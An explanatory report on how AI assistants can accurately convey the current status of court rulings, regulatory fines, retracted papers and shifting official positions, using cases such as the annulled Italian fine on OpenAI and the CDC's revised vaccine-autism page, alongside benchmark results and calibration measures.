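A European Commission decision stays in force during a challenge unless the company obtains a suspension under Article 278 of the EU treaty. To get one, it must show that its case is arguable and that waiting for the judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm, which the judge weighs against the other interests involved. Judges seldom regard a loss of money as irreparable, so fined companies usually pay provisionally, as Intel did, or provide a bank guarantee.

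An appeal against a ruling of the EU's General Court doesn't normally suspend that ruling. If the General Court annuls a fine and the Commission appeals, the annulment applies in the meantime and the company owes nothing. An assistant should therefore present the most recent ruling as in force, not the original fine.

Under 5 U.S.C. 705, a US federal agency's action normally takes effect even while a court is reviewing it, unless the agency postpones it or the court does so to prevent irreparable injury. Congress has made exceptions for some kinds of decision. When the Federal Trade Commission orders a company to stop a practice, the order generally takes effect after sixty days even if the company has gone to court, but its orders to sell off part of a business have to wait until the court proceedings end.

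Article 278 covers only challenges in the EU's own courts. National authorities enforce much of EU law, including its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A company that challenges a national authority's decision goes to a national court under national rules. An assistant that applied Article 278 to the Italian case against OpenAI would have been wrong about one of the two penalties.

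### The Italian fine on OpenAI

The case began with a bug on 20 March 2023 that let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other users' conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. In January 2024 it notified the company of alleged GDPR breaches. On 2 November 2024 it decided that OpenAI had violated the GDPR by training its models on personal data without first identifying a legal basis, telling users too little about this, failing to report the March 2023 breach to the Garante and having no system for checking users' ages. It fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

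The Garante announced the decision on 20 December. OpenAI called it "disproportionate" and said it would appeal, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* (2024). The company also said the fine was nearly 20 times its revenue in Italy during the relevant period.

According to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Rome court that heard the challenge, OpenAI's filing automatically suspended the order to run a campaign for the duration of the case. To suspend the fine, OpenAI needed a stay, which the court granted on 21 March 2025 on condition that the company guarantee the full €15 million within 60 days. The guarantee is dated 22 May. Because the guarantee protected the Garante against non-payment, the stay was weaker evidence that OpenAI would win than an unsecured stay would have been.

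On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in the EU deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country of that establishment. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so any national authority could act against it. On 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment and became the lead authority.

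The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before that date, and sent Ireland only the part of the case it considered ongoing. The court rejected this distinction, relying on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. The judge added that a court would otherwise have to examine the alleged breaches before it could settle who was entitled to examine them. The court did not consider OpenAI's nine other grounds, several of which concerned the breaches themselves.

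PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reports that the full reasons were published on 28 May 2026. The correct short answer to "Did ChatGPT break EU privacy law?" therefore changed several times.

| Date of the question | Status | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The Garante had decided but had not announced it | "Italy's data protection authority has alleged several breaches by OpenAI. I know of no published decision." |
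| From 20 December 2024 | Decision published | "Italy's data protection authority found that OpenAI did, and fined it €15 million. OpenAI says it will appeal." |
| From 21 March 2025 | Penalties suspended | "Italy's authority found that OpenAI did. A court has suspended the €15 million fine while it hears OpenAI's challenge, and it hasn't ruled on the breaches." |
| From 18 March 2026 | Decision annulled, reasons unpublished | "A court has annulled the Italian decision that OpenAI did. It hasn't published its reasons, so we don't know whether it disagreed about the breaches." |
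| From 28 May 2026 | Reasons published | "That is undecided. Italy's authority found that OpenAI did, but a court annulled the decision because the case belonged with Ireland's regulator. The court didn't rule on whether OpenAI broke the law." |

The answer for March 2026 is the easiest to get wrong, because "annulled" can be mistaken for "cleared". The day after the ruling, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described it as overturning "the substance of the authority's decision". The article also said that nobody had yet seen the reasons, and left open whether the court had objected to the breaches or only to the size of the fine. The court had considered neither. An assistant that retrieved the article today could easily repeat the early description.

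A court can also annul a fine while largely upholding the finding of a breach. Days before the Rome ruling, a court in Luxembourg annulled a €746 million GDPR fine on Amazon for its targeted advertising. Cross-Border Data Forum reports that the court largely upheld the findings of breach but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality before setting the fine. Both companies had their fines annulled, but only the Luxembourg court largely agreed that the company had broken the law.

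Saying that the Italian findings still stand would be equally wrong. The law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) describes the alleged infringements as remaining "intact". That is fair if it means they are still open allegations. But OpenAI had asked the court to strike out only the fine and the campaign, or to reduce the fine, and the court annulled the whole decision. As of March 2026, no other European authority had published a final decision on the launch of ChatGPT. In May, Canadian regulators found that ChatGPT had collected personal data without valid consent, but they were not applying EU law.

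### What could still happen in the case

ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations, but Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argue in *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026) that the ruling may have left nobody able to act. The Irish regulator's authority comes from OpenAI's establishment in Ireland, and the conduct at issue ended before Ireland had recognised that establishment. Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the point. The Rome court treated the transfer to Ireland as following plainly from the 2019 opinion, but it didn't explain how Ireland could punish earlier conduct. An assistant should therefore not tell users that Ireland will decide the matter.

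The Garante could also appeal, but it said on 19 March 2026 that it could not decide whether to do so until it had seen the court's reasons. Italian law allows no ordinary appeal in such cases, so the Garante would have to go to the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, which reviews only points of law. The usual time limit is six months from the judgment's publication, not counting August, or sixty days if the other side has formally served the judgment. The judge signed the reasoned judgment on 23 March. If the court filed it then, the six-month limit expired in October, but if the court filed it only in late May, the limit expires at the end of December.

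No public report of an appeal seems to have appeared by early December 2026, but the Garante may have lodged one that wasn't reported. An assistant asked about this should say that it has found no report of an appeal and give the date of its search. It shouldn't call the judgment final.

The Garante removed the decision from its website after the stay, which makes the official source harder to check than usual. Copies of Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) remain elsewhere, including one that a banking law site posted in December 2024, before the stay and the annulment. Academic commentary can be out of date in the same way. Chiara (2025) asked in the subtitle of *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* whether the fine was the last episode of the saga. An assistant that retrieved only these two documents would present the fine as current.

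### An investigation that has produced no finding

From December 2024 until the annulment, an assistant could at least report that an authority had examined the evidence and reached a conclusion about OpenAI. It can't say the same of the FTC's current inquiry into AI companies. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency confirmed sending Anthropic and OpenAI subpoenas over possible violations of consumer protection law. Later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

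A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, and an agency can issue one before it has concluded anything. The demand for testimony shows that the FTC wants more information, not that the documents were incriminating. The agency may close an investigation without action. It needs "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law to bring a complaint, and the complaint is still only an allegation. Many FTC cases end in a settlement in which the company admits nothing. An assistant should report such an outcome as a settlement and not call it a violation.

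If someone asks whether Anthropic and OpenAI misled consumers about safety, an assistant could answer, "The FTC is investigating whether they broke consumer protection law and has subpoenaed both companies. I know of no complaint or finding so far." It would be wrong to call the allegations "under appeal" or "disputed in court", because there is no decision to challenge. The Italian case was slightly further along in January 2024, when the Garante had set out specific alleged breaches but had not yet ruled on them.

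### How lawyers record what happened to a ruling

US lawyers must check the status of every case they cite, because a judge may reject an argument that depends on an overturned ruling. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, explain that legal editors at the main citators (Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite) read later decisions and label how each one treats the earlier case. The services then summarise these labels with signals such as coloured flags.

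Lawyers also add a short note on later history when they cite a case. Each of the common notes has a precise meaning.

| Note | What happened | Can one still rely on the ruling? |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | A higher court upheld the ruling in the same case | Yes |
| Reversed | A higher court overturned the result in the same case | Not on the points it rejected |
| Reversed on other grounds | A higher court overturned the result for an unrelated reason | Perhaps, on the point it left alone, but with less weight |
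| Vacated | A court cancelled the ruling, sometimes without deciding who was right | Not as a binding ruling |
| Overruled | A later decision in a different case rejected the legal rule | Not for that rule |
| Distinguished | A later court found that the rule didn't fit different facts | Yes, within its limits |
| Certiorari denied | The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case | Yes; the refusal is not an endorsement |

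"Reversed on other grounds" is the most useful of these notes for an assistant because it separates the result from the reason. Suppose a trial court rules that a contract is valid and that the seller broke it, and an appeal court reverses because the buyer sued too late. The buyer has lost, but the appeal court hasn't rejected what the trial court wrote about the contract. The Italian fine is similar, and a lawyer might describe it as "annulled for lack of competence, merits not reached". The cases differ, though, because no one has to follow a ruling from an authority that had no power to make it.

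A coloured flag is less precise. If a case decides five legal questions and a later court rejects its answer to one, a red flag on the whole case would put off a reader who needed only the other four. Citators also make mistakes. Demir and Canbaz cite two comparisons of the commercial services, from 2000 and 2018, which found that the services missed or mislabelled a substantial share of negative treatments. A clean result from a citator is good evidence that a ruling still stands, but not a guarantee, and lawyers are expected to read the later decision themselves.

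Decisions by regulators often have no citator, so people rely on timelines and news reports. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) gives the main dates of the OpenAI case, but it omits the stay of March 2025 and labels both the fine of December 2024 and the annulment of March 2026 as "in force". The labels presumably describe each step when it happened, and a person who reads to the end will understand this, but a program that extracted only the entry for the fine would report that OpenAI still owes €15 million.

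### Can models tell that a court has overruled a case?

The most direct test found that even the best models of mid-2025 often failed to identify an overruling when given the later opinion. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. They gave five models the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words, and asked which case or cases it had overruled. They then asked whether the later case had overruled the earlier one, and finally whether the earlier had overruled the later, which is impossible.

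| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the impossible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2% | 1% | 97% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made different errors when asked to confirm an overruling. Gemini answered "unknown" 131 times and wrongly answered "false" five times. GPT-5 answered "unknown" three times and "false" 55 times, so in 23% of cases it denied an overruling stated in the document it was given. GPT-5's errors are worse for users, who will probably look the case up if the answer is "unknown" but may cite it if the answer is "false".

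Some of these scores seem unlikely to reflect the models' ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named the overruled cases 173 times but confirmed the overruling only 100 times, although confirming should be easier. Qwen3 was among the top three models on a benchmark for long documents, yet it got almost nothing right except when the correct answer was "false". The prompts or the required answer format may have caused some of the errors. The first question also gave no credit to a model that named only one of two overruled cases.

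GPT-5 did much better on modern decisions. It named the overruled cases for 82% of the pairs whose later decision dated from 1954 or after, 54% for 1882 to 1953 and 35% for earlier ones. The last figure represents only six of 17 pairs, but the trend is clear. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to archaic language and mostly modern training data. Another possible reason is that GPT-5 had memorized the famous modern overrulings and didn't need to find them in the text.

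The test was easier than normal use in one way, because users usually ask about the older case and an assistant can't read the later decision unless it knows it exists. The test also can't show how often models wrongly say that a case has been overruled when it is still good law, since every pair was a real overruling and the only false claim was one that the dates made impossible.

Demir and Canbaz tested finer distinctions on 239 citations from real US decisions. Models had to choose whether the later court had invalidated the earlier case, criticised it, limited or distinguished it, noted a conflict, or cited it neutrally. Although the paper appeared online in May 2026, the models date from 2025, when it was presented at a workshop. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 79.1% correct, but a model that always answered "limited or distinguished" would have scored about 65%. With a more detailed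 set of 16 labels, the best score was GPT-5-mini's 67.7%.

The most important category for an assistant is "invalidated", which applied to 30 of the citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 21 of them and wrongly labelled about four other cases as invalidated. With the detailed labels, GPT-5-mini recognised only two of six direct overrulings and neither of the two reversals. It did better when a court merely mentioned that another court had overruled the case, finding 13 of 18. These samples are small, but a model that misses about a third of invalidated cases can't replace a citator.

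Not every error in this test matters. The difference between "criticised" and "questioned" is slight, and experts accepted more than one label for 46 of the citations. To allow for this, Demir and Canbaz also scored mistakes by severity, on a scale from 1 for a neutral citation to 5 for an invalidated case. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by an average of 0.39 points. Demir and Canbaz state in one place that the models received only the relevant paragraphs and in another that they received the whole opinion, so it is unclear how hard the task was.

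One of the models' mistakes could easily happen with news about appeals too. A court citing *Kail v. Heckler* corrected a party who had read that case too broadly, and the model concluded that the court had narrowed *Kail* itself. An assistant could similarly read that a judge "rejected the regulator's argument" about a procedural point and report that the judge had rejected the regulator's finding.

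### When the right ruling is missing

An assistant may also search for later history and find nothing that fits. It should then say so, but the newest test suggests that models often pick the closest match instead. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models 5,314 passages from US court opinions, each citing a case, and asked them to choose what the cited case had decided. For 1,670 of the passages, Demir replaced the correct answer with a similar one from another case, so that "none of these" became correct.

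The six ordinary language models still picked a wrong answer in many of those 1,670 passages, from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for the much older GPT-4o mini. Claude Haiku 5.5 was wrong in 81%, GPT-6 Luna in 67%, Mistral Small in 65% and GLM 5.3 Flash in 62%. All six models were available in October 2026, but they are mostly small and cheap, and Demir ran them at their lowest reasoning setting. The laboratories' strongest models may do better. Demir did not test overruled cases directly, but names them as one of several ways authority can be missing in practice.

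A model can avoid these errors by declining more often, but it will also miss more right answers. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, picked a wrong answer in only 30% of the altered passages. It also answered "none of these" for 26% of the passages that contained the right answer, compared with 4% for Gemini. Demir got a better balance by accepting Gemini's answer only when a second model, pplx-decider, agreed. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all passages, while the share sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. A lawyer would probably accept that tradeoff, since an extra check takes minutes and a wrong citation in a court filing can lead to sanctions.

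Demir cites a public tracker that by October 2026 listed 2,203 court matters involving AI errors, 1,264 of them from that year. In 933 matters, someone had cited a real authority for something it didn't support. An assistant that only checks whether a case exists would miss these errors, and would also miss that a later court had overruled a real case.

### Outdated and unsettled matters in the news

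Most people will hear about an appeal from the news. The largest test of how AI assistants handle news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put a common set of news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025, and graded the answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Serious sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy problems.

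Some of the errors were outdated answers. Asked who the Pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis in some answers, although he had died in April and the cardinals had elected Leo XIV in early May. Assistants with web access should have got this right, and they may be more likely to miss a court's stay, which gets far less coverage than a new pope. But the study's headline figures combine outdated answers with invented details, and it didn't measure how often assistants misstate the status of a legal case, so its 45% is not an error rate for questions about appeals. The study also tested versions of the assistants that are now about eighteen months old.

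There are signs of improvement. In an earlier BBC study, *Representation of BBC News Content in AI Assistants* (2025), its journalists found significant problems in 51% of answers from December 2024. The figure was 37% in the BBC's part of the larger study, though some of the fall may be due to differences in the questions.

The earlier study includes an example of the opposite error, treating a decided case as open. When the BBC asked Gemini whether Lucy Letby, a British nurse, was innocent, it replied that it was up to each individual to decide and left out her convictions. Juries had by then convicted Letby of murdering seven babies and trying to murder others, and the Court of Appeal had refused her permission to appeal. The answer could have mentioned that some experts disputed the medical evidence, but it needed to start with the convictions.

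Whether an assistant may describe someone as guilty during an appeal also depends on the country. In England a conviction takes effect at once, and an appeal doesn't restore the presumption of innocence. In Italy, Article 27 of the constitution preserves that presumption until the conviction is final. An assistant asked about an Italian defendant with a pending appeal should therefore say that a court has convicted them but the conviction is not yet final.

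## What if the official status and the evidence disagree?

When the evidence doesn't support the responsible body's position, an assistant should report that position accurately and then say what the evidence supports. It should seldom rely on its own reading of a single study, because models are bad at judging errors. Often it doesn't need to, because other researchers have already examined the question and published their findings.

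### A retraction that came thirteen years after the evidence

In December 2010 *Science* published a paper by Felisa Wolfe-Simon and colleagues reporting that GFAJ-1, a bacterium from Mono Lake in California, could grow by using arsenic in place of phosphorus, which every known organism needs. Two studies in the same journal contradicted this in 2012. According to Scientific American's *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy*, those studies suggested that the microbe was very good at storing arsenic where it did no harm but did not use it to live or reproduce. KQED's *A science journal pulled a controversial study about a bizarre life form* adds that several groups failed to replicate the original results, and that contamination may have skewed them.

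*Science* retracted the paper on 24 July 2025. Its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, said the journal used to retract papers only for fraud or misconduct, but now also retracts them when the experiments don't support the key conclusions. Nobody had found misconduct (Science Media Centre Spain, *‘Science’ retracts controversial article on bacteria that used arsenic to grow*). The authors stand by their findings and say the decision departs from best practice for publishers, according to Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025).

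An objection that the journal needed to show misconduct before retracting the "arsenic life" paper would be weak, because COPE's guidelines also accept honest error as a ground for retraction. A better objection is that the journal used a retraction to settle a scientific disagreement that researchers had already argued out in print. The biologist David Sanders, who had long called for the retraction, denies that it sets a dangerous precedent and blames reviewers, editors, journalists and authors for a 15-year struggle (*The 'arsenic life' paper's retraction is good*, *Times Higher Education*, 2025).

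The case for arsenic-based life was about as poor in 2024 as it is now. The paper's official status has changed since then because the journal had widened its criteria for retraction. An assistant that relied on status alone in 2024 would have called the paper peer-reviewed and unretracted, which was accurate but very misleading. The retraction also shouldn't lower anyone's confidence much further, because Thorp's reasons were largely the 2012 studies, and a reader who had already taken those into account would be counting them twice.

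Today an assistant could answer, "*Science* retracted the paper in 2025 because its experiments didn't support the conclusion. Two studies had contradicted it in 2012. The authors disagree with the retraction, and the journal did not accuse them of misconduct." The assistant could leave out the authors' objection and still be right about the biology, but it should include the objection if someone asks about the dispute.

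### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

In the second case, the official position moved away from the evidence. On 19 November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism, which had said there was no link. The CDC now called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause it. The agency kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk and a footnote explaining that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, told *The New York Times* that he had ordered the change.

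Medical bodies objected at once. Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, said more than 40 high-quality studies covering over 5.6 million people in seven countries had shown no link. The American Medical Association also criticised the change. In December a World Health Organization committee on vaccine safety reviewed the newer research and again found no causal link.

The new wording is hard to refute because it claims so little. No study can rule out an effect of every possible size, only limit how large an undetected effect could be. For example, in a study published in 2019, Anders Hviid and colleagues followed 657,461 Danish children, 6,517 of whom were diagnosed with autism. Children who had the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine had 0.93 times the rate of autism of those who had not, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.85 to 1.02. Even at the top of that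 range, with a baseline risk of about 1%, vaccination would lead to about two extra cases in 10,000 children. An effect of that size is "not ruled out", but few parents would guess that the phrase could mean so few cases.

The Danish result doesn't cover every vaccine. In a 2012 report, the US Institute of Medicine judged that the evidence was inadequate to accept or reject a causal link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. An assistant can concede that some vaccines have been studied less than others, but it should add that inadequate evidence of a link is not a sign that one exists.

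No published test seems to have compared how assistants answered before and after the change, but we can infer what would go wrong. A model with no web access and a training cutoff before November 2025 would give the CDC's old position as its current one, though it would be right about vaccines. A model with web search would find the new page and, if its software treats government sites as the most reliable, might repeat the new text as the scientific consensus. A useful test would therefore ask both what the CDC's position is and whether vaccines cause autism, because only the right answer to the first question changed on 19 November.

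### What the developers' rules require

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents on how their models should behave, and Anthropic's deals with this conflict more directly. In *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic wants Claude's uncertainty to follow evidence and sound reasoning, even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". It also wants Claude to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to", and it treats deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

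Other passages limit how Claude should use this freedom. Anthropic wants it to be wary of promoting its own views because it talks to so many people that its nudges could affect society more than one person's would. By default, it should also keep its opinions on contested political topics to itself. That rule doesn't cover the CDC case, though the politics around vaccines could lead a model to apply it there. Whether vaccines cause autism is a factual question, and Anthropic does not ask for vagueness about facts.

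Under these rules, Claude should not quote the CDC page and stop there, because Anthropic counts technically true statements and selective emphasis as possible forms of deception. Leaving the CDC out would also be hard to justify, because Claude should volunteer information the user would probably want. The honesty rules don't specify how much an official position should count as evidence in its own right, or what makes a reason for disagreeing with experts a good one. Anthropic says it may write narrower guidelines, including on how to weigh search results of differing reliability, and that it won't publish all of them.

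OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 and, according to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, organised it around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". Another is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves. Both values favour telling the user about the CDC's change and about the studies, but they don't determine which should come first or whether the model should say that the agency is wrong.

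The earlier editions had more specific rules on objectivity. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" as a guideline. OpenAI (2025) explained in the October 2025 edition that a user must explicitly override a user-level rule, whereas context alone can override a guideline. So an assistant might drop the caveats for a user who wanted short answers, even if the user hadn't asked it to, but it would still have to be objective.

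The October 2025 edition also included a commitment that people using ChatGPT should have "easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new texts and reports that this group of commitments is unchanged. Information about vaccine safety seems to qualify, but "trustworthy" could mean official or well supported, and in November 2025 the official information differed from what the evidence supported.

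Mowshowitz quotes a new passage that warns a model against "substituting its own judgment". The passage is about a model deciding what people really want or what society should choose. It could be read as an instruction to defer to the CDC, but it doesn't tell a model to withhold its assessment of a medical study. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new edition is that many of its examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. A government agency that contradicts most of the research would have been a good one to include.

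Models don't always follow these documents either. The website edition of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* comes with a warning that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it. In OpenAI's own tests of compliance with its Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. Those scores cover all kinds of rules, so they don't show how the models handle official positions.

### The case for deferring

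Institutions often have data that an assistant can't access. In July 1999 the CDC told doctors to stop giving RotaShield, a new vaccine against a stomach virus, after 15 reports of infants whose bowel had folded in on itself. The published trials had not established that risk. An assistant that relied on its own reading of the trials over the agency's announcement would have given parents dangerous advice. Similarly, when MIT reviewed the materials preprint, it examined evidence that nobody outside the university could see.

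Models are also bad at telling a serious error from a trivial or imaginary one. In a follow-up to his April 2026 test of retraction knowledge, Thelwall gave the same three open-weight models the full text of articles from eight MDPI journals. He asked whether each article contained "any clear errors" in the design or application of its methods, and told the models to leave out errors they were unsure about. They claimed clear errors in 58% to 100% of the articles they judged, depending on the model and journal.

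The first three columns of figures below give the share of articles with a claimed error, for two of the journals and for all eight combined. The last column shows how little a user could learn from such a claim, assuming that one article in ten is unreliable and that the model catches all the unreliable ones.

| Model | *Humanities* | *Sustainability* | All eight journals | Highest possible chance that a flagged article is unreliable |
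|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 70B | 58% | 86% | 80% | 12.5% |
| GPT OSS 120B | 58% | 95% | 89% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97% | 100% | 99% | 10.1% |

Out of 1,000 articles, 100 are unreliable and GPT OSS flags 889. Even if the 889 include all 100 unreliable articles, the chance that a flagged article is unreliable is 100/889, or 11.2%, compared with 10% for all the articles.

The models' reports don't establish that most articles contain errors. Thelwall checked 30 articles by hand and found that some of the reported errors weren't errors, while others were real but minor, such as a missing decimal point. Two reports were plausible but too complex for him to be sure. The rate of reported errors also varied much more by model than by journal, which suggests that it depends more on differences between the models than on the quality of the papers. DeepSeek's figures are the least certain,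 because it often didn't follow the required format and gave a usable answer for only about three-quarters of the articles.

The strongest current models may be better at telling sound papers from bad ones, but nobody should assume so until someone has tested them on both.

### The case against

An assistant that deferred to official status would have been wrong about GFAJ-1 until *Science* retracted the paper on it in July 2025. Few retractions come that late, but delays of a year or more are common.

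An official body can also come under the control of someone who wants a particular answer, as critics of Kennedy say happened at the CDC. Its name, web address and reputation stay the same, so software that ranks sources by reputation won't detect the change. Comparing 1999 with 2025 suggests what an assistant could look for instead. In 1999 the agency announced new reports of harm, and later studies confirmed the risk. In 2025 it presented no new data of its own, the order came from a politician, and medical bodies with no stake in the order rejected the result. Even after such a page, the agency's case counts for a disease outbreak may still be the best available, but an assistant should check the evidence behind any other change the agency makes on the same subject.

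Institutions also tend to decide narrower questions than the one the user has in mind. *Science* decided that one paper's experiments didn't support its conclusion, not that arsenic-based life is impossible. The CDC's new sentence is about whether studies have excluded a link, but a parent wants to know whether there is any good reason to expect one. An assistant that presents the official answer to the narrow question as the answer to the broad one will mislead people, even if it quotes the institution accurately.

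An assistant can have good grounds for disagreeing with an agency even though Thelwall found that models can't spot methodological errors in single articles unaided. To answer a question about GFAJ-1 or vaccines, an assistant only has to report what many specialists found, which is much easier. On vaccines, the CDC disagreed with most experts in the field, so the assistant's own opinion hardly mattered.

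An AI model's training data on vaccines comes partly from the CDC's old page and the many sites that copied it, so the model's reading of the evidence may be last year's official position in different words. Naming particular studies, with their sizes and results, helps to show that the answer is based on more than that, provided the assistant has opened the studies and isn't citing them from memory.

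### Reporting both, and where that fails

The middle position is to state the official status and the evidence separately. If a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, the assistant might reply, "No, the evidence doesn't show that vaccines cause autism. Large studies in several countries have found no link. In November 2025 the CDC changed its website to say that a link hasn't been ruled out, but it offered no new data, and the American Academy of Pediatrics and a World Health Organization committee disagree." The assistant should check the CDC's page before describing the agency's current position, because the page may have changed again.

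This works well for both cases here, and for the *Science* paper on chatbots and conspiracy beliefs, whose finding other researchers had also tested. It works less well in some common situations.

If nobody has repeated a study, there may be no separate evidence to report. Suppose a journal retracts an obscure paper for unreliable data, the authors object, and no other group has studied the question. The assistant should follow the journal's decision and mention the authors' objection. It shouldn't try to judge who is right, because Thelwall's models did that very badly. The editors may be wrong, but they have probably seen more of the evidence than the assistant has.

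The two statements can also create a false balance. A reader who hears that the CDC takes one view and a medical academy another may conclude that experts are evenly divided. Listing more organisations on each side doesn't help much, because the number of organisations that hold a view doesn't show how strong the evidence for it is. The assistant has to say plainly which view the studies support. Some users will see that as taking sides against their government, but a vague answer would misinform everyone else.

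Sometimes only the official decision matters. A parent who asks which vaccines a school requires needs the current rule, even if the rule is unwise. A company that asks whether it must pay a fine needs to know whether a court has suspended the fine. An assistant can add that the decision is open to criticism, but the criticism doesn't change what the parent or company has to do.

It may also be unclear whose position counts as official. A journal can withdraw its own papers, but the CDC can't withdraw other people's research. When the CDC rewrote its page, it withdrew only its own earlier statement, and the Danish study's status didn't change. That same year Kennedy had called on the *Annals of Internal Medicine* to retract another Danish study, which covered about 1.2 million children and found no increase in autism with the aluminium in early childhood vaccines. The journal refused. An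 assistant asked about that study should say that it remains published, and that Kennedy demanded its retraction but had no power to retract it.

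## Can a model's stated confidence reflect a claim's status?

A model's stated confidence reflects a claim's status only to a small extent. It helps to show whether the model remembers a paper correctly, but it is a poor guide to how strong the paper's evidence is, and it can't reflect a retraction or court ruling that came after the training cutoff. An assistant should therefore look up a claim's status even when the model seems sure of the claim.

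### How to measure calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let C be the model's confidence in an answer, between 0 and 1, and let Z be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Calibration is perfect if, for every level of confidence c,

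Pr(Z = 1 | C = c) = c

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. It sorts N answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers n_b in the bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

The Brier score has no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c_i in each answer and its result z_i:

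Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − z_i)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose someone asks a model what ten clinical trials reported. The model is 90% confident in five of its answers and 60% confident in the other five.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 60% | 5 | 2 | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 |

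The ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15, and the Brier score is (0.85 + 1.40)/10 = 0.225.

If the model had instead given 60% for all ten answers, its ECE would have been zero, because six of the ten were correct. But the user could no longer have told which answers were more likely to be right, and the Brier score would have risen to 0.24 to reflect this loss. The Brier score is also a "proper" scoring rule, meaning a model gets the best expected score only by reporting its real estimate.

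Discrimination is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.71 for the ten answers in the table and 0.5, or chance level, for the model that always gave 60%.

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) report in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that got 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, it would also have had to withhold 52% of its correct ones. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have had to withhold about 28% of them.

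Demir's test with missing legal authority shows the same problem in a real model. Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, to imitate the probabilities of the decision model Jev. The trained model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.025, but it still picked a holding in 31% of the passages that had no correct one.

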